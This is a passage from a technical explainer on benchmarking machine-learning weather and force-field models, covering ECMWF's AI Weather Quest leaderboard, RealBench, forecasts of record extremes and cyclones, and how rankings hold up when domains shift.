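The reference is ERA5T, the first release of ERA5, which ECMWF may later correct. ECMWF runs the competition, produces the reference data, supplies the leading physical forecast and enters its own models. It has reduced the resulting risk of bias by publishing the scoring code and, after each season, all the submitted forecasts, so anyone can recompute the results.

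### The first year's results

ECMWF has published full participation figures for the first two seasons. The participation numbers in the table come from *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026), and the comparison with climatology comes from *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026).

| | September–November 2025 | December 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
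| Teams | 35 | 37 |
| Models | 60 | 66 |
| Teams eligible for the overall season ranking | 13 | 18 |
| Teams that beat climatology at both lead times | 5 | 7 |
| First place | MicroEnsemble | MicroEnsemble |

The number of teams beating climatology rose, but their share of eligible teams only rose from 38% to 39%. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) had attributed an increase during the first season to teams improving their models. A later analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that most of the growth came from new models. Among models that took part in at least 80% of weeks, the number with positive scores stayed fairly stable. Existing teams may still have improved, since a better version entered under a new name counts as a new model.

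MicroEnsemble is a group led by Microsoft researchers. Its model, MicroDuet, corrects forecasts from ECMWF's physical ensemble (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*). One part of the correction learns the typical error in the forecast probabilities for each place and time of year. The other blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology. The team applies both parts to the physical forecast and to a version that a neural network has already corrected, then averages the results.

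In the first season, MicroDuet ranked top for every variable and both lead times. Its lead was clearest for rain, for which the corrected physical forecasts from all six national and international centres in the comparison did worse than climatology. Averaging the six forecasts gave a positive score, but MicroDuet's was about twice as high in week three and three times as high in week four. Two of the paper's authors work at ECMWF, and one of them helps run the Quest, but the scores come from the public procedure.

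A much simpler correction came close to the top in the second season. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China entered LPM, which came second for week three and third for week four. For temperature and pressure, it subtracts the average error of the last few weeks from ECMWF's physical forecast. For all three variables, it blends two sets of probabilities, one based on the physical model's own past forecasts and the other on ERA5. It involves no training. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* includes these scores:

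| Variable | LPM, days 19–25 | ECMWF's physical model, days 19–25 | LPM, days 26–32 | ECMWF's physical model, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

LPM was worse on pressure and better on the rest. A method this simple is a good baseline for testing claims that a trained network has improved on the physical forecast.

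Models trained only on past weather, with no physical forecast as input, have not done as well. Talib and colleagues compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's physical forecast over the 26 weeks. MicroDuet was significantly better for all variables and lead times, while the best purely learned model and the best hybrid were significantly better only for rain. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes one of ECMWF's learned entries, which finished slightly ahead of the physical forecast on the average of the three variables.

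These significance tests treat the weeks as independent. The target weeks do not overlap, but the tropical and ocean patterns that make a forecast possible at this range can last for months, so results from neighbouring weeks may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, the 26 weeks would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. MicroDuet's lead is unlikely to be luck, because it holds across two seasons and six combinations of variable and lead time. The order of the teams just below it is much less certain.

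ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers that gave presentations for March to May 2026. CMAandFDU, from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, had come second in the first season. MicroEnsemble's absence from the list does not show that it lost its lead, because the advisory board had warned against featuring the same teams every time. ECMWF (2026) reports that more than 45 teams and 200 people from over 20 countries had taken part by the end of the first year. It identifies post-processing and combining several models as the most productive approaches.

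### Missed weeks

In the first season, 22 of the 35 teams did not qualify for the overall ranking because they missed a week or did not forecast every variable. Fahamu, a team at a regional climate centre in Kenya, has no overall score for the first and tenth weeks. It ran one of ECMWF's open models on rented processors at about $40 per forecast, and ECMWF singled it out for its temperature and pressure forecasts.

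Some of the causes have nothing to do with forecasting skill. MicroEnsemble had to work at weekends because the physical forecasts it needed arrived late in the submission window. The competition's forum, run by ECMWF, has notices about possible failed submissions in March 2026 and a server disruption in June.

The advisory board discussed the problem in January 2026. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026) notes that teams could already send missing forecasts by email, and that similar competitions tolerate one missed week per season. The organisers said they could not change the rule during the first year but might consider doing so for the second. The rules still require all 13 weeks.

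The submission window closes on day 4 and the first target week begins on day 19, so a forecast emailed a week late still comes before the outcome. But it could use a week of newer observations, which is a real advantage at this range. If the organisers accepted late forecasts, they would have to require them to use the original starting data.

Scoring a missed week as climatology seems better. A team with a season score of 0.08 that missed one typical week would drop to about 0.074, a mild penalty for a broken server. Entrants could not exploit the rule, because they can already submit 20% for every category whenever they expect to do badly.

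### How to read the leaderboard

After the first season, ECMWF compared an average of AI models with an average of physical ones and concluded that AI had higher global scores for every variable and lead time. But several of the strongest "AI" entries depend on a physical forecast, which they correct, so readers could easily misread the result as showing that learned models had replaced physical ones. From its second year, the leaderboard will label each model as purely learned, post-processing or hybrid, which should prevent most of this confusion.

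In January 2026 the advisory board also asked for a disclaimer that no single metric can describe a model's performance. ECMWF drafted one, adding that a global average hides regional differences and that learned models may not obey physical laws such as the conservation of energy. Averaging over variables also hides differences. Fahamu's temperature forecasts scored close to climatology, but its rainfall forecasts scored between −1.0 and −1.5, so its overall average was strongly negative.

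Examples of successful forecasts need more caution than the rankings. In November 2025, MicroEnsemble's forecast of a cold spell in the eastern United States became public about four weeks before the cold spell arrived in mid-December. The corrected physical forecast missed it. But Guan and colleagues chose this example after they knew the outcome, and one success doesn't show how often the same model gives false alarms, whereas the season score counts every week.

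### The second year, and daily scoring

The second year keeps the lead times and the three original variables, and adds two new variables. From August 2026, entrants could try out the new variables without competing, before the new season opened on 12 November. The first is the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics over one to two months. ECMWF scores it with a skill score based on the Brier score, because the phases have no order from low to high. The second is the number of days with tropical storms, forecast in three categories for the ocean basins active in that season.

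ECMWF will also add regional scores and release every forecast as soon as the submission window closes, instead of after the season. Early release makes it easier for outsiders to confirm that a forecast came before the event. It also lets rivals study a successful model during the season, though they can't use its forecast for the same week.

Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* applies continuous testing to ordinary weather forecasts. It ranks AI and physical models live, updates their scores daily using standard metrics, and provides an open toolkit. A real-time forecast must start from data available at the time, so it can't benefit from the later observations in ERA5. Because the benchmark scores forecasts daily, it also accumulates evidence faster than the Quest, although forecasts from neighbouring days overlap heavily. A live leaderboard is strictly prospective only if it stores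 each forecast before the event. If an organiser runs the model a few days later on archived data, the test is only as reliable as the evidence that nobody changed the model in between.

### What prospective tests cost

The most obvious drawback is how long it takes to compare models. Suppose the weekly gap in RPSS between two models has a true average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. To detect that gap 80% of the time, a competition needs about 50 independent weeks, or almost four seasons, and more if neighbouring weeks are correlated. By then, most entrants will have replaced their models.

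Models can also change while the test is running. MicroDuet's correction retrains every day on the latest data. This is legitimate because it uses only information available at the time, but the score then applies to the retraining procedure rather than to one fixed model. The same is true of GenCast, which is retrained yearly. ECMWF lets teams update their published model descriptions whenever the method changes, and keeps the earlier versions. A stricter rule would require teams to declare at the start of the season which parts may update automatically, and to rename the model if anything else changes.

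A prospective test cannot be repeated exactly. A model built in 2027 cannot have a prospective score for autumn 2025, and seasons, like test years, differ in difficulty. ECMWF reports especially high skill during the El Niño–Southern Oscillation event of 2026, a large shift in Pacific Ocean temperatures that makes weather around the world more predictable. Scores may rise during such a period even if the models have not improved. Organisers can separate the two effects by running a few frozen old models every week beside the new ones. If the frozen models' scores also rise, the weather has become easier to predict.

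Prospective testing partly offsets its drawbacks by freeing more data for training. Schloer and colleagues had to keep five years, 2007 to 2011, out of their training data to have an independent test period. A builder who uses future weather for the final test can train on every year in the archive. The builder still needs some past data for validation, since development would be too slow if comparing two settings took four months.

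## Why benchmark results fail in new domains

Even a test on future weather covers only the variables, places and reference data that its organisers chose. A model that did well on it can still perform poorly for someone whose starting data, measurements or weather differ from the benchmark's. To understand such a failure, it helps to identify what changed, then check the size of the errors and the models' ranking separately, because either can change without the other.

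| What changed | Example | Size of the errors | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Five-day cyclone tracks, started from the operational analysis instead of ERA5 | 4–14% smaller for four unchanged models | Same |
| The truth data | One-day temperature forecasts, scored at weather stations instead of on ERA5 | Two to three times larger | Nearly the same |
| The quantity that matters | Seven-day heatwaves instead of average temperature error | Not comparable | A different model leads |
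| The range of conditions | Record-breaking weather instead of all weather | Larger | Depends on the metric |

Someone choosing between models mainly needs their ranking to stay the same in the new domain. A grid operator deciding how much reserve power to keep also needs the errors to stay about the same size.

If the new domain has the same kinds of cases as the benchmark but in different proportions, users can reweight the benchmark's scores, as with familiar and unfamiliar protein–ligand complexes. Reweighting doesn't help if the benchmark contained no cases of the kind they care about, or if the same input now has a different right answer, as when station thermometers replace ERA5 as the reference.

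### RealBench: eight models on the weather of 2025

The first three rows of the table come from *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight learned weather models on weather from 2025. It scored forecasts of up to ten days against ERA5, against ECMWF's operational analysis and against observations from 11,539 weather stations. The table omits the eighth model, NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components, because it has scores only for the upper air on ERA5.

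| Model | One-day temperature error on ERA5, K | On the operational analysis, K | At stations, K | Seven-day temperature error on ERA5, K | Seven-day heatwave score | Five-day cyclone track error, km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 0.72 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 1.93 | 0.353 | 366 |
| Aurora | 0.72 | 0.84 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 0.252 | 338 |
| FengWu | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2.29 | 1.80 | 0.279 | 371 |
| FuXi | 0.71 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 1.81 | 0.283 | 331 |
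| GraphCast | 0.70 | 0.89 | 2.33 | 2.03 | 0.259 | 371 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.85 | 1.03 | 2.46 | 2.58 | 0.165 | 429 |
| Stormer | 1.09 | 1.26 | 2.67 | 2.04 | 0.275 | 305 |

FengWu's one-day temperature error is 0.71 K against ERA5 and 2.29 K against stations, mostly because ERA5 itself differs from the stations by 2.14 K. That difference arises partly because a grid cell averages over hills, towns and water, while a thermometer measures one spot. If it is independent of FengWu's forecast error, the forecast error accounts for only about √(2.29² − 2.14²) ≈ 0.82 K, close to FengWu's 0.84 K error against the operational analysis. A farmer who uses the raw forecast for one valley still gets the full error, although a local correction could remove part of it.

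The station data also have a flaw. To remove faulty readings, Li and colleagues divide each station temperature by the ERA5 temperature, both in degrees Celsius, and substitute the ERA5 value if the ratio exceeds 6. This rule rejects plausible measurements near freezing. A reading of 1.4 °C fails if ERA5 gives 0.2 °C, while a reading of 60 °C passes if ERA5 gives 12 °C.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the models systematically lose accuracy when the operational analysis replaces ERA5. Their own results support this near the ground but not higher up. Seven models have scores on both datasets at five lead times, which gives 35 comparisons for each variable:

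| Variable | Error larger on the operational analysis | Equal | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature two metres above the ground | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| Height of the 500-hectopascal surface | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Li and colleagues used different versions of Aurora, FengWu and GraphCast for the two datasets, so those comparisons change both the model and the data. They used the same versions of AIFS, FuXi and Pangu-Weather for both, and these models' errors at 500 hectopascals were equal or smaller on the operational analysis at every lead time. This is probably because the operational analysis comes from a newer physical model than ERA5 does and describes the upper air more accurately, which would outweigh ERA5's look-ahead. Near the ground, the operational analysis also resolves hills and coastlines that ERA5 smooths out, so a model that has learned ERA5's smoother temperatures loses accuracy there.

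Li and colleagues compared every cyclone forecast with the same observed tracks, so their track results separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the truth data. Starting from the operational analysis reduced the five-day error for the four models that kept the same version. Real-time inputs therefore do not always make a learned model worse.

### Heatwaves and cyclones in RealBench

FengWu has the smallest seven-day temperature error, but AIFS is better at predicting heatwaves a week ahead. RealBench defines a heatwave as at least three days in a row with a maximum temperature above the 90th percentile for the time of year. A predicted heatwave counts as a hit if its days overlap enough with those of a real one, and the score is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. AIFS caught 53% of heatwaves and FengWu 37%. False alarms made up a similar share of their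 predictions, 49% for AIFS and 45% for FengWu. FengWu's low average error may come partly from blurring, which lowers the predicted peaks.

All the models did worse on cold surges than on heatwaves. For one-day forecasts, AIFS scored 0.513 on heatwaves and 0.370 on cold surges. Li and colleagues suggest that recent training data contain too few cold extremes. But they set the thresholds using data from 1979 to 1990, and the climate has warmed since then, so fewer days count as cold surges. This score tends to be lower for rarer events even if the forecasts are equally good, so the gap doesn't show that the models are worse at predicting cold.

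Every model predicted tropical cyclones that were too weak, with central pressures that were on average 10 to 40 hectopascals too high. Stormer had the smallest five-day track error but the coarsest grid, and its central pressures at five days were 23 hectopascals too high. A port deciding whether to close would learn little about the likely wind from Stormer's track score.

RealBench doesn't include a physical forecast or climatology as a baseline, so it can show that learned models have large errors at stations and in cyclones, but not that a physical model would do better.

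### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

The models in RealBench were trained on years that included strong cyclones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training data contain no strong cyclones. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

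Sun and colleagues trained four versions of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For the first version, they used all the data. For the second, they removed any data containing cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. For the other two, they removed such storms from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

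All versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary benchmark would have given them similar scores. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained without strong storms from just one region did better, which the research group describes on its website, envfluids, as promising evidence that a model can learn from storms in other regions.

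The design gives good evidence about the cause, because the versions differed only in their training data and having less of it had not reduced their general accuracy. However, the study covers only one fairly old model, and 20 storms are too few for precise estimates.

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 had no local precedent, but GraphCast predicted it well. The model may have learned from similar events in other regions, a possibility that *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines.

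A cyclone can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared track forecasts for 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather beat the physical models overall but did worse than they did on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. These storms are rare, so they had little effect on the average.

Newer models have improved more at forecasting the position of cyclones than their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with GenCast and FGN, a later ensemble model from Google DeepMind. They used each ensemble to estimate how likely a storm was to be at each location, then checked the estimate at the storm's true position. Across 41 storms in 2025, FGN did better than the physical ensemble on about 90%, and GenCast did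 better than the physical ensemble on 78%. They excluded another 12 storms because too few ensemble members produced a recognisable cyclone.

Both learned models still predicted peak winds that were too low, even after fine-tuning on operational analyses. Their wind speeds stayed close to those in ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. This suggests that the training data is a cause. Results from a newer system, WeatherNext Cyclones, support that explanation and show that learned models can avoid the problem. It was trained on a database of observed cyclones as well as on atmospheric analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the system's intensity forecasts beat those of HAFS, a specialised physical model with a much finer grid.

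### Record heat, cold and wind

Cyclones are rare, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, built a larger test from record-breaking local temperatures and winds. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Many belonged to the same events, such as the Siberian heatwave, so the number of independent cases is far smaller.

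GraphCast and FuXi generally had smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast across all weather. But for record-breaking weather, the physical forecast was more accurate than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their strength, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

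But a monthly record is not always new to a model, because a record temperature for March may be ordinary for May at the same place. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, but the record limits don't account for those years.

The growing underestimate is also partly what a perfect forecast of the average would produce. Suppose the outcome $y$, measured from its long-run average, is the sum of a predictable part $f$ and an independent unpredictable part, both normally distributed. If $f$ accounts for a share $R$ of the variance, the average forecast among cases with outcome $y$ is

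$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid y] = R\,y$$

With $R$ = 0.9, outcomes two standard deviations above average have forecasts averaging 1.8 standard deviations above, and outcomes four standard deviations above average have forecasts averaging 3.6. The shortfall doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 without any failure to extrapolate, because the most extreme outcomes tend to be those where the unpredictable part was also large.

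Other results from Zhang and colleagues are harder to explain this way. The physical forecast's advantage was largest at short lead times, when most of the weather is predictable. It also had the smaller error when the team selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, using those in which both it and GraphCast had forecast a record.

### What happened when the metric changed

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, re-examined the question with several metrics. The Zhang among them is the first author of the earlier study. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution forecast with operational versions of three learned models on records in 2022. Their published rates for heat imply the following counts for every 1,000 records that occurred, combining lead times from one to ten days:

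| Forecast | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

The physical forecast catches about twice as many records as Aurora but raises nearly nine times as many false alarms. A test restricted to records that occurred leaves out the false alarms, so it favors forecasts that predict extremes too often. The physical forecast generally came first when Biegert and colleagues used such a test, but it came last at longer lead times when they used a weighted squared error that counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

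Based on the counts in the table, the physical forecast is a better choice than Aurora if missing a heat record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A health service that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer the physical forecast, while a factory that has to shut down at each warning might not.

Much of the difference comes from how often the models predict extremes, not from how informative their forecasts are. After correcting for this, Biegert and colleagues found that all four forecasts were similarly informative, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also recalibrated the forecasts and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and that the ranking stayed largely the same up to record thresholds.

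### Records in ensemble forecasts

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a learned forecast of the average outcome and a physical forecast of one possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It used the Brier score to evaluate three-day forecasts of whether a heat record would occur. FGN improved on the physical ensemble's score by 24%, and GenCast improved on it by 21%.

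The comparison also included a post-processed version of the physical ensemble, which improved on the raw one by 14%. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 9–16% for the post-processed ensemble. A simple statistical correction therefore removed one of the physical model's largest disadvantages, but not all of its deficit.

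These results used the operational analysis as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 record cases in it and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 were in both. When they switched to ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble did better on records at some lead times. This is probably because the operational versions of GenCast and FGN had learned the finer detail of the operational analysis. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, scoring best against ERA5 and worst against the operational analysis.

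Weather station observations were a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, with records defined from each station's own history, FGN improved on the physical ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. GenCast improved on it by 7% and 16%.

For record heat, at least, the newer probabilistic models now do better than the physical ensemble, although Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to have similar difficulties with records. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a model can forecast most local records well and still fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, so their result is weak evidence about record rain or wind.

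### Loss of skill after about ten days

Longer forecasts also take a model away from its training data. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and after the first one the model's inputs are its own earlier outputs. Small errors accumulate, and the inputs can become unlike any weather in the training data.

Eventually the forecast becomes worse than climatology. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from climatology, and let $a$ be the typical size of the predicted departures divided by that of the real ones. If the forecast has no average bias, then relative to climatology's mean squared error of 1, its own is

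$$1 + a^2 - 2a\rho$$

The forecast beats climatology only if $\rho > a/2$, so a forecast with realistic variability ($a$ = 1) needs a correlation above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, its typical error is 10% larger than climatology's. Shrinking the predicted departures to 40% of their size makes the typical error 8% smaller than climatology's, although it adds no information to the forecast.

The models tested in RealBench differ widely in their ten-day forecasts. Pangu-Weather's error for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface grows from 61 metres at seven days to 88 metres at ten, while FengWu's is 65 metres at ten. In the original WeatherBench, using the average for each week of the year as the forecast gave an error of about 83 metres. That test used other years and a coarser grid, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Pangu-Weather becomes less accurate than the weekly average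 between seven and ten days and FengWu does not. At one day, the two models' errors differ by only nine square metres per second squared in geopotential (about one metre of height), so a ranking of one-day forecasts gives little indication of the gap at ten days.

Probabilistic models can avoid the problem by widening their range of predicted outcomes until it matches climatology. Even then, doing much better than climatology is hard, as most eligible teams in the AI Weather Quest found at lead times of three and four weeks.

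Projecting the climate decades ahead differs from forecasting the weather because the starting weather no longer matters and greenhouse gas levels may be outside the range in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two minimum requirements for learned climate models. Users must be able to change influences such as greenhouse gases independently, and developers must test the models under conditions outside the training data. A model can score well on ten-day forecasts without meeting either requirement.

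### Force fields that fail in simulation

Molecular simulations also feed a model its own outputs, over far more steps. A force field calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Learned force fields approximate slow quantum calculations. Benchmarks usually measure their average force error on held-out arrangements, but a user running a simulation calculates the forces, moves the atoms forward in time by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), and repeats.

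Simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an arrangement of atoms where the predicted forces are badly wrong, the run has a 63% chance of reaching at least one. A test set of 10,000 arrangements drawn at the same rate would have only a 1% chance of containing one, so the benchmark would probably miss the problem.

*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu et al., 2022) tested learned force fields by running simulations of systems that included small molecules, water and a battery material. Force fields with low force error did not reliably produce stable simulations or correct physical properties.

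Models can also fail on structures unlike those in their training data. In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose force fields (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) trained mostly on crystals near their lowest-energy arrangement. All three tended to underestimate energies and forces for surfaces, defects and other strained structures. Because the error was systematic, a little extra training data corrected much of it.

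Some newer models fail for a reason that developers can test directly. In a physically consistent force field, the forces $\mathbf{F}$ follow from the energy $E$:

$$\mathbf{F} = -\nabla E$$

Some models save computing time by predicting forces separately instead of deriving them from the predicted energy, so the two may not be consistent. Atoms can then return to their starting positions with more energy than before, and a long simulation may heat up for no physical reason. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) found that among models that conserved energy in simulations, lower benchmark errors went with better predictions of physical properties.

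On Matbench Discovery, eqV2 M, which predicts forces separately from energy, is good at finding stable crystals but ranks low overall because it does poorly on heat conduction. The heat conduction test covers small vibrations around a known crystal structure, so someone simulating melting or a chemical reaction still needs a separate test.

### When accuracy in one domain predicts accuracy in another

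*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with realistic changes of domain. In one, models look for tumours in microscope images. They train on images from three hospitals, with a fourth used for validation and a fifth for testing. A standard model was right on about 93% of held-out images from the training hospitals but only about 70% of those from the test hospital. Other datasets test models on wildlife photos from new camera locations or on molecules with new scaffolds.

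*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many models in their original domain and in a new one. For many datasets, the models fell close to a straight line when the two rescaled accuracies were plotted against each other. Scores were lower in the new domain, but the better models generally stayed better.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a model separates two classes with a weighted sum of measurements, each made up of a signal and equal random noise. In the new domain, every signal is $\alpha$ times as strong and the noise $\gamma$ times as large. If $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, the old and new accuracies satisfy

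$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.5, a model with 84% accuracy falls to 69% and one with 98% falls to 85%. Their ranking can't change because the new domain affects every measurement in the same way.

The order can change if models rely on different measurements and only some of them stop working. Suppose one tumour detector uses only the shape of the cells, while another also uses the colour of the stain, which happens to be linked to tumours at the original hospital. At the new hospital, shape works as before but colour has no link to tumours. With signal strengths of 1.5 for shape and 1.32 for colour, the accuracies are:

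| Detector | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 93% | 93% |
| Shape and colour | 98% | 87% |

Miller and colleagues found that the tumour dataset in WILDS was an exception to the linear relationship between accuracy in the original domain and accuracy in a new one. Models with similar accuracy at the original hospitals differed widely in accuracy at the new hospital.

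The weather results fit this account fairly well. Station measurements add a similar mismatch to every model's errors. The four models that kept the same version throughout RealBench ranked in the same order for seven-day temperature at stations as on ERA5: FuXi, AIFS, Stormer and Pangu-Weather. For heatwaves, AIFS moved ahead of FuXi because the score depends on predicting strong peaks as well as on a low average error. For records, forecasts of the average were compared with forecasts of one possible outcome, so there was little reason to expect the order to hold.

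Before relying on an existing ranking, a user can test a few of the ranked models in the new domain, choosing ones that differ in design and training data. If their order stays the same, the ranking is probably a useful guide to similar models. Models that were all trained on ERA5 give weaker evidence, because they may share a weakness that comparing them can't reveal.

### Designing a test for a new domain

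The most direct test is to hold out a whole part of the domain. The right part depends on the intended use:

| Intended use | Data to hold out |
|---|---|
| Forecasting for a region with few observations | All training examples from a comparable region |
| Warning of unprecedented storms | The strongest storms everywhere |
| Simulating a new material | A whole family of materials, including strained structures |
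| Predicting a system under new settings | A range of parameter values beyond the training range |

Removing strong cyclones from one region's training data tests whether a model can apply what it learned from other regions, while removing them from every region tests whether it can extrapolate. FourCastNet performed differently on the two tests, which shows why a benchmark should report them separately. The builder should also train a control model with the same amount of data removed at random, because a drop in accuracy could otherwise come from having less data.

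Retraining a large weather model for each held-out region is expensive, so some benchmarks can only test models as already trained. They can still report scores by distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance as the margin by which an event exceeded the old record, but that margin is known only after the event, and errors tend to grow with it even for a good forecast. A distance calculated from the model's inputs, such as the difference between today's atmosphere and the most similar day in the training data, avoids both problems and lets a forecaster see in advance that a situation is unlike the training data.

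For rare events, the benchmark should fix the thresholds in advance and count false alarms as well as misses. Where reference datasets disagree, as ERA5 and the operational analysis do on record-breaking events, it should score models against at least two of them. If the ranking of two models depends on which dataset is used, reporting a tie is more accurate than naming a winner.

Developers can then state a domain of validity, the conditions under which they have evidence that the model works. A statement for an imaginary weather model might read:

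- Tested on temperature and wind from one to seven days ahead, started from ECMWF's operational analysis
- Checked at weather stations in Europe and North America, where the typical one-day temperature error was 2.3 K
- Underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones
- Not tested on rainfall, or on temperatures more than 2 K above the highest in the training data for that place

A forecasting centre in West Africa could tell from this list that it needs to run its own comparison against station data before using the model. If the centre publishes the results, the developers can extend the statement to that region.
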